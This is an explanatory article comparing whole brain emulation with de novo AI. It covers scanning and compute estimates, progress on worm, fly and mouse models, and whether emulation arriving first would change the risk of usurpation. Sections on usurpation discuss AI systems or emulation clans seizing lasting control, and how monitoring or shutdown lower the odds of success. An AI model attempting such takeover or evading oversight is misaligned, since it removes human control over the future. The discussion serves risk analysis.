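# Whole brain emulation or AI first: how likely each order is, and what it would mean for risk

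## What are the two routes, and why would their order matter?

Whole brain emulation is the proposed copying of a particular human brain into software, closely enough that the software behaves as that person would, over years as well as minutes. Most AI research instead pursues human-level ability by designing or training systems without copying anyone's brain. Either route could in principle produce a digital mind that does the work of a capable adult. Nobody has emulated a human brain. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers have built basic models of nearly all the neurons in a worm and in a fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000. Since the 1990s, a small number of philosophers, economists and computer scientists have asked which route will produce such a mind first, and whether the order changes the risk that humanity loses control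 of its future.

### Copying a brain, learning from it, or doing without it

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap by two Oxford researchers. It describes how engineers would create an emulation by scanning one individual's brain at very fine resolution, turning the scan into a software model and running the model on a computer.

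The word "emulation" sets a higher bar than "simulation". Treat a brain as a state x that changes from moment to moment by some rule f, in response to inputs I, and that produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule matches f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow and no copy would track its original indefinitely. They therefore suggest a less strict test, in which the model's errors are smaller than the noise already present in a living brain. The copy may then diverge from the original, but only in ways that the original's own noise could have produced.

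Sandberg and Bostrom also define levels of success. A modest result would show basic brain activity such as sleep or waking. A "species generic" emulation would have the full range of human behaviour and learning but would not be a copy of any particular person. An individual emulation would resemble one person's brain more than any other and keep most of that person's memories and skills. Only an individual emulation is whole brain emulation in the strict sense. A model that reproduces some useful workings of a brain but no whole person is a partial brain emulation.

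De novo AI is AI that engineers design or train without copying brain biology. Brain-like AI, also called neuromorphic AI, falls between de novo AI and emulation because it uses principles of how the brain works without copying any individual brain. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) treats the three as separate paths to human-level AI.

Three ways of making a clock illustrate the difference. Emulation is like measuring every wheel of an old pendulum clock and cutting an exact duplicate. The craftsman need not know why a pendulum keeps time, and the duplicate will lose the same two minutes a day as the original. Building brain-like AI is like studying the old clock until you see that a swinging weight beats at a steady rate, then designing your own clock around a pendulum. Building AI de novo is like making a clock that counts the vibrations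 of a quartz crystal, without studying the old one.

The two routes require different kinds of knowledge. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, emulating a brain requires a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change, but comparatively little understanding of why the whole brain thinks. Eth points out that brain-like AI requires more conceptual understanding and less detailed knowledge of the brain.

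Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are de novo AI. Engineers build a very large network of simple numerical units and adjust its settings until it predicts text well. Biology loosely inspired these units, which are called artificial neurons, but nobody obtained the settings by examining a brain. A language model isn't an emulation even though it learns from human writing and can imitate a given author, because in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms such imitation reproduces outward results but not their internal causes.

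Neuromorphic (brain-like) AI is hard to separate cleanly from other AI or from emulation. Nick Bostrom, in a 2014 article for The Conversation, described it as having "elements cribbed from biology", and he listed neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning from reward) among the things already known about how the brain works. Read broadly, that description could cover much of modern AI. On the emulation side, Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between brain-like AI and emulation. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on a reading-group post by KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, observed that drawing principles from brains and copying them in detail are ends of a continuum. A project could set out to copy a brain and stop partway with something useful.

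### Four possible orders

Language models already exist, so the question is which route will first reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Authors use different thresholds for AGI. Eth requires a system at least as smart as humans in most or all facets of intelligence. Bostrom's article uses a survey's definition of human-level machine intelligence, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Two forecasters may therefore agree about the technology but give different dates for AGI. An emulation of a capable adult, running at a useful speed, would meet either threshold, and Eth counts emulation as one kind of AGI.

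Four orders are worth distinguishing.

| Order | Does emulation precede de novo AGI? | Does emulation precede every other AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation first | Yes | Yes |
| De novo AI first | No | No |
| Brain-like AI first | Possibly, if emulation comes second | No |
| AI first, which then builds emulations | Only if the AI that builds them is brain-like | No |

The last row overlaps with the two above it, since the AI that builds the emulations must be de novo or brain-like. It has its own row because emulations would then be a product of AI, and would possibly arrive before AI had gone far beyond human ability. Anna Salamon raised this possibility in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. In this scenario, a "partially controlled" AGI would make emulations, and more sophisticated AGI would follow. If the software that helped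 the engineers fell short of AGI, the case would count as emulation first.

The two right-hand columns differ in the row for brain-like AI, and much confusion in this debate comes from conflating them. To use invented numbers, a forecaster could put 60% on emulation arriving before de novo AGI and only 10% on emulation arriving before every other kind of AGI. The 50-point difference is the probability that brain-like AI comes first, emulation second and de novo AGI last. Someone who heard only the 60% would think emulation was likely to come first, although the forecaster gives that a 10% chance.

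Those futures are plausible because, as Salamon noted, the inputs to emulation (computing hardware, brain imaging and models of neurons) also help researchers develop brain-like AI. This kind of link, where progress on one technology brings another closer, is called technology coupling.

### Usurpation, and why the order might affect it

The question is urgent because of the risk of usurpation, which means taking lasting control from humanity without its consent. This definition excludes a seizure of power that people reverse within a year, because the control would not last. It also excludes a society knowingly handing authority to machines, wisely or not, because that society would have consented. If people slowly lost influence because digital workers undercut their wages, the loss would be serious, but it would not be usurpation because nobody would have seized control.

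An attempt at usurpation is a different event from a success, and the probability of success has two factors. For a single possible attempt,

P(usurpation) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Training that gives an AI system better motives lowers the chance of an attempt, while monitoring, computer security and the ability to switch the system off mainly lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. Changing the order of arrival could also affect only one of these chances. For example, if emulated guards could watch an AI at its own speed, they might stop more attempts even though the AI was just as inclined to make them.

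Most writing on AI takeover is about the danger that an AI system might seize power for its own ends. But people might also seize power with the help of AI systems that do exactly as they are told, and emulations might seize it for themselves, since they are copies of people and people have staged coups. Salamon warned that a "clan" of copies of one upload (the older, informal word for an emulation) could take over by economic means or by hacking. Counting only takeovers by AI systems acting for themselves would make emulation look safer than it is.

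Usurpation is also different from a rapid rise in machine ability. Eth distinguishes "takeoff", in which an AI quickly becomes far more intelligent, from "takeover", in which it gains control. Salamon's list of possible end states reflects the same distinction, since it includes both a controlled and an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, alongside totalitarianism and human extinction.

The order could matter because the first digital minds would probably help to build the next ones. Copies of human researchers would help build later AI if emulations came first, and AI systems would help if de novo AI came first. Emulated researchers could design AGI sooner than biological ones, because engineers can copy software across many machines and move it to faster hardware. The builders' motives would also differ, since an emulation would begin with those of the person scanned, whereas a trained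 system has whatever motives its training produced. If emulations came first, more capable AI would probably still follow, so the world would go through two transitions, each with its own risks.

Even if it would be safer for emulation to come first, trying to hurry it along would make sense only if the effort could change the order, would not bring brain-like AI forward instead, and would do enough good to justify the resources spent. Salamon thought that emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, but she was "most uncertain about" whether anyone could make it come first.

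### A short history of the question

Robin Hanson, an AI researcher who later became an economist, considered one order in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay dated 8 March 1994 and published in the magazine *Extropy*. He supposed that AI might prove so hard that people would learn to copy brains before they could design a mind. He compared uploading to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, and AI to writing a program from scratch. Most of the essay concerns wages, population and the evolution of values in a world full of uploads. Hanson also asked whether uploads might take over by force, which he treated separately from their displacing human workers.

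Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap was the first systematic treatment of the engineering of emulation. It grew out of a workshop held on 26 and 27 May 2007 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, with Hanson among the participants. The workshop deliberately left aside social consequences and ethics, but the roadmap lists the risk that another technology, such as AI, might overtake emulation as one reason for estimating dates.

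Discussion turned to safety soon afterwards. Salamon's abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports that the vast majority of those at a workshop connected with the 2009 Singularity Summit thought emulation would offer a safer route to AGI. This was an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend, so it is better evidence of opinion in one community than of whether emulation is actually safer. The abstract is for the talk with Shulman already described. Salamon gave the talk at AGI-11, the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released the video and transcript in 2014 (MIRI, 2014).

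Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider readership. It describes AI and emulation as two of several routes to minds far beyond the human level, and discusses whether emulation would be a good development. Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 27*, highlights the two considerations that have shaped the discussion since, which are the link between emulation and neuromorphic AI and the second transition that may follow the first. Eth's 2017 paper is largely a reply to Bostrom on these points.

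The announcement of Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) linked renewed interest in emulation to shorter expected timelines for AGI, which had led some people to ask whether neurotechnology could advance fast enough to change the order. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) then set out to update the 2008 roadmap. In 2026, a memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, examined two kinds of hope. The older one was that emulation might serve as an alternative path to powerful AI. The other was that emulations might supply large amounts of trusted human thinking during a critical period, which they could do even if AI came first, as long as they arrived while that thinking was still useful.

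## What would a human brain emulation require, and how far has the work got?

To emulate a particular person, a team would have to preserve and scan the brain, reconstruct its wiring from the images, fit a functional model of how its cells respond and change, run the emulation on a computer, and check it against the original. No team has completed all these steps for any animal, though researchers have done large parts of the work for worms and flies.

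Most of the figures below for a human brain come from the 2026 memo on the LessWrong forum, which drew heavily on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the memo's calculations and wrote most of its appendices. The figures are rough estimates, useful for orders of magnitude and for seeing which assumptions matter most.

### Preserving and scanning the brain

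A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, connected at roughly 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. To see which neurons connect, a microscope must resolve details of about 15 nanometres, several thousand times finer than a human hair. No known method can do this in a living brain. Functional MRI blurs together everything within about a tenth of a millimetre, and the best light microscopes for living tissue reach only about a millimetre deep.

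The scan would therefore destroy the brain. Technicians would first fix the tissue with chemicals that lock its structure in place, then cut it up and image the pieces. The team could not go back and correct a mistake, such as failing to stain for a protein that later turned out to matter, so the memo's author expects any careful team to practise on whole mouse brains before scanning a human one.

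Electron microscopy, the established technique, forms images with a beam of electrons, which resolves far finer detail than light. The tissue must be in slices about 30 nanometres thick, and a human brain would yield 30 to 40 million of them. The memo's estimate starts from a mouse brain, which would take 20 microscopes about four years to image, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. The microscopes cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, so the memo's author put the total at around $100 billion.

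In expansion microscopy, technicians instead infuse the tissue with a gel that swells in water, which stretches the tissue to 16 to 24 times its original width. Two points 15 nanometres apart end up about 300 nanometres apart, far enough for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. By the memo's estimate, scanning a human brain this way would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion.

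That comparison is too favourable to expansion microscopy, because the memo's $4 billion estimate depends on a combination of tools that nobody has built, whereas the $100 billion is for machines that exist. LICONN, the best method demonstrated so far for dense tissue, took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that pace a human brain would need about 900,000 microscope-years, far more than with electron microscopes. The $4 billion estimate assumes that engineers can combine LICONN's tissue preparation with a microscope that works 56 times faster, which exists but does not yet resolve enough detail to trace neurons. That sum would buy roughly 16,000 such microscopes at $250,000 each, but it excludes the wages of the 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers that a one-year scan would require.

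Expansion microscopy has a second advantage, which may matter more than cost: it can show which proteins are present. Electron microscopes produce greyscale pictures of shape, in which receptors that work quite differently can look identical. Expanded tissue can be stained with fluorescent antibodies that label particular proteins, four to six at a time and perhaps 20 over several rounds, though each round adds time and money. Max Schons, who led the project that produced the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, allowed in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that scientists might find they need hundreds of molecular labels to model a neuron accurately. In that case, every estimate here is too low.

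### Reconstructing the wiring

The next step is to turn the images into a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the raw images of a human brain would take up between one and three trillion gigabytes (1–3 zettabytes). The useful content would take up only a few million gigabytes.

Software traces each neuron through the stack of images, but it can split one neuron into fragments or merge two into one, so people proofread the tracing. According to Schons, proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches.

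Proofreading used to be the largest cost of mapping a brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. As Schons reports it, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the project might take 17 years. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that scores how much a proposed join between two fragments looks like a real neuron. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost roughly $90 million to $260 million by Wellcome's figures, about the same as imaging.

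The nonprofit E11 Bio is taking a different approach to the same problem. It makes neurons produce different combinations of proteins, so that each cell carries its own colour code and software can match up its fragments. With both advances and expansion microscopy, Schons now projects that a full mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million. So far, the largest mouse volume that anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain.

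For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the whole process would have to cost about one cent per neuron. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, by scaling up today's prices for microscopes and storage. The memo estimates $4 billion for the scan by assuming better instruments, and predicts that advanced AI will make proofreading almost free.

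### Fitting the rules: responding and learning

A connectome shows who is connected to whom, but it cannot run. Somebody has to supply the functional model, and this has two parts that differ greatly in difficulty. Let V stand for the electrical state of all the neurons, W for the wiring and the strength of every synapse, I for the input from the senses, and m for the chemical surroundings, such as hormones. Then

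V(t+1) = F(V(t), W(t), I(t), m(t))

W(t+1) = W(t) + G(V(t), W(t), m(t))

The rule F covers how neurons respond from one millisecond to the next. In a common simple version, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, incoming signals raise the cell's voltage, which drains away over time. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires and starts again. More detailed versions divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels that carry current through its membrane, which takes about 100 times more computation. Neuroscientists have tested such equations for decades but still do not know how much detail a faithful copy requires.

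The rule G covers learning. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and neurons grow new connections and prune old ones over days and weeks. These changes depend on protein synthesis, gene activity, sleep and stress, and researchers understand them much less well.

An emulation without G is frozen, because W never changes. A frozen copy of a lawyer might follow a question and begin a sensible answer, because its synapses still hold the original's knowledge. But once its neural activity had changed, it would have no record of the conversation, and it could never learn a new client's name. According to the memo, such a copy might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. A person's beliefs and habits shift with experience over years, so a frozen copy would not fully reproduce the person even if every synapse were correct on the day of the scan.

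Measuring how synapses change (G) is hard because electron and expansion microscopy, which can show a synapse's molecular state, destroy the synapse. A researcher who wants to know how a synapse changes over six hours can therefore inspect it at noon or at six o'clock, but not both. Comparing different synapses at the two times gives an average, which mixes the effect of learning with the ordinary differences between synapses. Researchers can measure cells in a dish repeatedly, but those cells lack the activity and chemistry of a living brain. They can also scan a living person repeatedly without surgery, but each reading averages over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different learning rules would produce the same average.

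One way round this is to take a very large number of measurements. For each one, technicians would grow neurons of known types, stimulate them in a controlled way, fix them at a chosen moment and read out their state. The memo's appendix puts each measurement at $30 to $100, so a million would cost around $100 million and a hundred million between $5 billion and $10 billion. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the number of measurements needed. Most of the expense would be shared across the field rather than repeated for each person emulated, since people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which the wiring changes.

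The memo argues that the learning rules would have to be accurate because even small errors would matter. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory, and a tiny variation in one enzyme measurably affects how people think, whereas patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. On this view, a copy with slightly wrong rules would be like the original person after long exposure to an unfamiliar drug. This evidence is indirect, however. Benzodiazepines work by strengthening fast inhibitory signals between neurons, so their effect on memory shows that errors in F could be serious too.

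Even F needs more than a wiring diagram. Randi and colleagues used light to stimulate the worm's neurons one at a time while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes the connectome did not predict, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside synapses. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The most complete recordings cover about 80% of neurons in young zebrafish and 50% in the worm, and are usually too slow to catch individual signals. In mice the record is about a million neurons out of 70 million. For a human brain, engineers would have to infer how cells behave from their structure and chemistry, and no one has yet shown that this works.

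### Running the model

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* includes a fairly detailed reference model with five compartments per neuron, updated 10,000 times a second. Each synapse needs about eight arithmetic operations per update, or 80,000 a second. Multiplying by the number of synapses gives

1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second.

The neurons add only about 2%. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that the memo uses as its unit, performs about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second of the kind that brain models require. Based on processing speed alone, an emulation would need about 200,000 chips. But the chips would also have to fetch the state of every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second, which would push the requirement towards a million.

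Nearly all of this work is unnecessary, because a neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second on average, so nothing is happening at a given synapse during more than 99.9% of updates. Software can instead update each synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating in one step how it has changed since the last signal. By the memo's estimate, this method and lower-precision numbers reduce the load to what a few thousand chips could handle, even after allowing for learning, which the reference model omits.

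Memory determines the number of chips, because they must hold the current state of every synapse, whether or not it is active. With learning included, that takes about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so the model needs roughly 40,000 chips, which cost $80,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. The memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips, or $40,000 an hour, assumes that engineers could delete some synapses without harm, and the lower end of its range, 10,000, assumes they could delete most of the weakest ones. Nobody has tested such deletion in a detailed brain model, so $80,000 an hour is the safer figure.

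The same design limits speed. Each update covers 100 microseconds of brain activity, and every chip must finish before the next update begins. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per update. The neuron calculations take about 11 of those, leaving nine for handling synapses and passing messages between chips. At ten times human speed, the chips would have only 10 microseconds, too little for the neurons alone, so this machine's limit is about five times human speed. A larger machine could put fewer neurons on each chip, but it would cost more, and at 100 times human speed a single message across the network would take all the time available for an update. New hardware built for the purpose might do better.

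An hour of work from such an emulation would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on its speed, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The memo cites a forecast of chip production to estimate that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One percent of them could run about 20 emulations.

Software that did the brain's useful thinking without copying its biology might need far less computing power. The memo cites researcher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of about 10^15 operations a second for matching the brain's cognitive work. But such software might not count as an emulation, because it leaves out the biology.

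The simulations built so far fall well short of these designs. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120th of real-time speed and covered about five minutes of brain time, which implies roughly ten hours of computing. It had about 600 synapses per neuron, a tenth to a fifth of the number needed. The chips spent much of their time waiting for data from one another.

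*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the project's findings, identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. Computing isn't what holds the field back at present. A consumer gaming computer can run a simple model of every neuron in a fly, but there is still no convincing digital fly.

### Checking the copy

Researchers can test a model by checking whether it predicts brain recordings that were not used to build it. They can also give it a real or simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. A third test is to silence or stimulate the same neurons in the model and the animal, then compare the effects. This test is the most demanding, because a model with the wrong mechanism may still match ordinary activity but fail when its neurons are manipulated.

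Good performance at a task is weak evidence that an emulation is faithful, because a program can steer a virtual insect to food without working anything like an insect's brain. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, calls validation "a test of correspondence" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026). It wants developers to compare activity inside the model with activity in the living animal, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular.

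Checking the accuracy of a human copy would be very difficult. The original brain would no longer exist, and any recordings from before the scan would cover only tiny regions. Friends could question the copy about shared memories, which would expose gross failures. But errors in the learning rules might take months to show, and by then nobody could say how the original would have changed in that time.

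The authors of the 2025 report also set a much lower bar, which helps in judging current work. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition, define a "minimal brain emulation". Such a model must

- cover approximately all the neurons
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses
- represent a diversity of cell types
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit
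- run on the timescale at which neurons fire.

The web edition counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 95% of the neurons, up from 90% in the earlier edition. A model that cannot learn can still qualify. Meeting the criteria makes a model a candidate for a faithful emulation, but doesn't show that it is accurate.

### How far researchers have got with each animal

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most relevant model | Minimal brain emulation? |
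|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in about ten individuals | 136 neurons in a simulated body | No, too few neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | Single circuits, or programs that predict activity | No |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and a male nervous system | About 127,400 simple neurons | Nearly, but weak on cell types |
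| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre | About 50,000 neurons of visual cortex | No |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | 86 billion neurons with guessed wiring | No |

**The worm.** Sceptics often point out that scientists have had the worm's connectome since 1986 and still cannot emulate the worm. The best model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical much like a real one. Its builders checked only five of the neurons against direct electrical recordings, and adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity looked right. The model does not learn, and it falls short of the 95% threshold even if we count only the 150 or so neurons in the worm's head.

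The worm has been hard to emulate for reasons unrelated to its size. It bends and twists so much that microscopes lose track of its neurons, and as many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Predicting its neural activity also takes a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead at most. If their scaling trend holds, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Their networks are simulations rather than emulations because they do not copy the worm's wiring.

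Young zebrafish are transparent, which makes them the best vertebrates for recording brain activity. A group from Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours, then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the fish's connectome in 2026. Researchers rarely have both activity and wiring data from a single animal. With both, they could test how much of a brain's behaviour they can predict from its structure. Models of the zebrafish brain are still partial. One uses the real wiring of about 3,000 neurons to reproduce how the fish holds its gaze, and another predicts activity across the brain from earlier activity without using the connectome, but neither is a minimal emulation.

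**The fruit fly.** Philip Shiu and colleagues came closest in 2024. They used the connectome of an adult female fly to build a model of about 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synapses. They fitted only one parameter, the overall strength of a synapse, so that sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding muscle's neuron about as strongly as in real flies. When they stimulated or silenced other neurons in the model, its responses matched experiments in 91% of 164 cases, most of which involved feeding or grooming.

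That is strong evidence that wiring alone explains a good deal about some reflex-like behaviours, but it doesn't show whether the model gets anything else right. The model's neurons are silent unless stimulated, and it has no learning, no hunger and almost no chemical signalling beyond excitation and inhibition. It passes the 90% threshold for neurons, but whether it passes the 95% threshold depends on which count of the fly's neurons is used. Its clearest weakness is on the cell diversity criterion, because its neurons differ in little more than their wiring and whether they excite or inhibit others.

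Google Research, Janelia and other partners have since published a better connectome, a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, in *Cell*, as Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes. The map joins the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, in one animal. It gives modellers the wiring through which the brain controls the legs and wings, which Shiu's model lacks, and so removes an obstacle to building a better emulation.

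### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026) reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a body. Millions of people saw posts saying a fly had been "uploaded".

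Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined Shiu's brain model with existing models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body's sensors to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and uses it to direct the body. Two types of neuron steer, another sets walking speed, and others trigger grooming and feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from its brain. The team set by hand how strongly each selected neuron affects the body. Separate controllers, trained beforehand to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon Systems also concedes that the visual activity was "somewhat 'decorative'", with little influence on what the fly did.

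Critics focused on those controllers. The Carboncopies Foundation argued that the connectome triggers ready-made routines, and that a body already able to walk can turn even a noisy signal into a convincing step. The activity shown on one side of the video came from the visual model, but Shiu's model selected the behaviour.

A team led by Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. *The digital sphinx* (2026), the paper on this work, shows that a realistic gait is no evidence of a realistic brain, because the fly's body walked even when connected to a worm's nervous system. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* (2026), that a random network might have produced a walking fly in Eon's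 set-up as well.

The parallel is imperfect because Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, whereas Eon says it set its links by hand and trained only the lower-level controllers. The Transmitter, however, reported that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces. Either way, the gait came from training outside the connectome. The connectome may still contribute to the decisions to groom or feed, which Shiu's team had tested against real flies in 2024. Eon could measure how much it contributes by scrambling the connectome, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether the fly still behaves sensibly.

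Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model. He also co-wrote the 2025 report and owns shares in Eon, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said publicly that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). By the report's criteria, the virtual fly ranks the same as Shiu's 2024 model, because adding a body did not change the brain. Both are close to a minimal brain emulation but far from a faithful one.

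### Mice and people

Work on mammals has not yet passed the minimal test. The reconstructed cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and modellers have built working versions of small parts of the visual cortex, but these cover too little of the brain to pass. The human sample is of similar size, about 0.00007% of the brain, and at the time of the 2025 report people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Fudan's simulation has the right number of neurons, but its makers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, so it fails the requirement for an accurate connectome.

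Schons thinks a convincing emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons would have to come first, at a cost of around $100 million. He suggests about $1 billion for a mouse and tens of billions for a human, and warns that costs could easily be ten times higher. He expects the first models to pool measurements from many brains, because no single brain will supply enough data, so even the human emulation would not be a copy of a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom call this kind of emulation "species generic".

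## What is the case that emulation comes first?

Robin Hanson and a few others have argued that emulation could come first even though it is far from finished. Their case has three premises: engineers can copy a brain without a theory of intelligence, AI built by other means will take a very long time to match people broadly, and enough money could bring emulation soon. The order depends on both arrival dates, so a strong version of one premise can make up for a weak version of another. Emulation could take a century and still come first if de novo AGI were due in 2150, but a crash programme that delivered emulations in 2040 would be ten years too late if AGI were due in 2030.

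### Can engineers copy a brain they do not understand?

The first premise comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, and Hanson makes the same point with his comparison to porting a program. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he described the porting tool as an emulator, software that makes the new machine behave like the old one for the old program.

Someone writing an emulator can ignore how the old program works but must know exactly what the old machine does with each instruction, a requirement the premise leaves out. In a brain, the cells and synapses are the machine, and nobody has a complete description of how they behave.

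In *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulation), Hanson argued that because a brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, good enough models of every type of brain cell, combined with a good enough scan, would behave as the original brain does. He reasoned that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the physical features that carry signals should be largely insulated from everything else in the tissue. Artificial ears and eyes already rely on this. Cells are small and can do only so much, so researchers should eventually learn how each type turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson allowed up to a millennium for understanding the cells, so this part of his argument supports the claim that emulation is feasible, but not that it will come soon.

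Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, thinks that emulating a brain without understanding it will probably fail in practice, but he is much more hopeful about a reverse-engineered version. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) describes how the two programs would differ. An emulation made without understanding would be a gigantic list of neurons, their properties and their connections. A reverse-engineered one would look more like ordinary machine-learning software, with recognisable parts such as a "value function", and a scan would fill in one person's memories and habits.

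His most detailed example is the release of milk. While a mother's young suckle, certain neurons in her hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood. Although this behaviour is simple to describe, researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of individual neurons, and a working model appeared only in 2008. The cells turned out to coordinate partly by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Those researchers knew exactly which behaviour they were trying to reproduce, but a team copying a whole brain often would not.

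Neurons can also respond to input from hours earlier. An animal that feels sick a few hours after tasting something new learns to avoid it, but does not learn this if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. The taste starts two chemical processes in the relevant neurons after 15 to 30 minutes. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. A laboratory that assumed these neurons respond only to the last few seconds of input would be unable to make sense of its data. Byrnes adds that neurons can store information by changing which genes are active, and that many receptors trigger chains of reactions that can alter almost anything about a cell, over almost any period.

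Byrnes suspects that the brain has about as many types of component as it has circuits. If it instead combined a few types into a vast number of circuits, the components would be easier to study than the circuits. The thalamus, for instance, has an unusual type of junction where three neurons meet instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through its dendrites. He also doubts that the brain has more than a few thousand distinct functional parts, because about 20,000 genes must specify them all as well as the rest of the body.

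These examples are better evidence that copying will be slow than that it will fail. The oxytocin researchers did eventually build a model from the cells up. Knowing what a receptor does to its own cell is also much less than a theory of intelligence, so Sandberg and Bostrom's premise still holds if read literally. But Byrnes's argument weakens the hope that the premise makes emulation easy. If a model behaves wrongly and nobody knows what the faulty circuit is for, the team cannot tell which of the many omitted details to go back and measure.

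Defenders of the premise can reply that testing will partly substitute for understanding. Shiu's fly model, for example, did well on feeding and grooming without any theory of how a fly thinks. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue between researchers, describes another kind of test, suggested by Sandberg. Researchers would take an artificial network that performs a known computation, disguise it as brain tissue, simulate a scan of it, and check whether their software recovered the computation. This would expose errors in scanning and reconstruction, but not the omission of a biological process that nobody had thought to include in the fake tissue.

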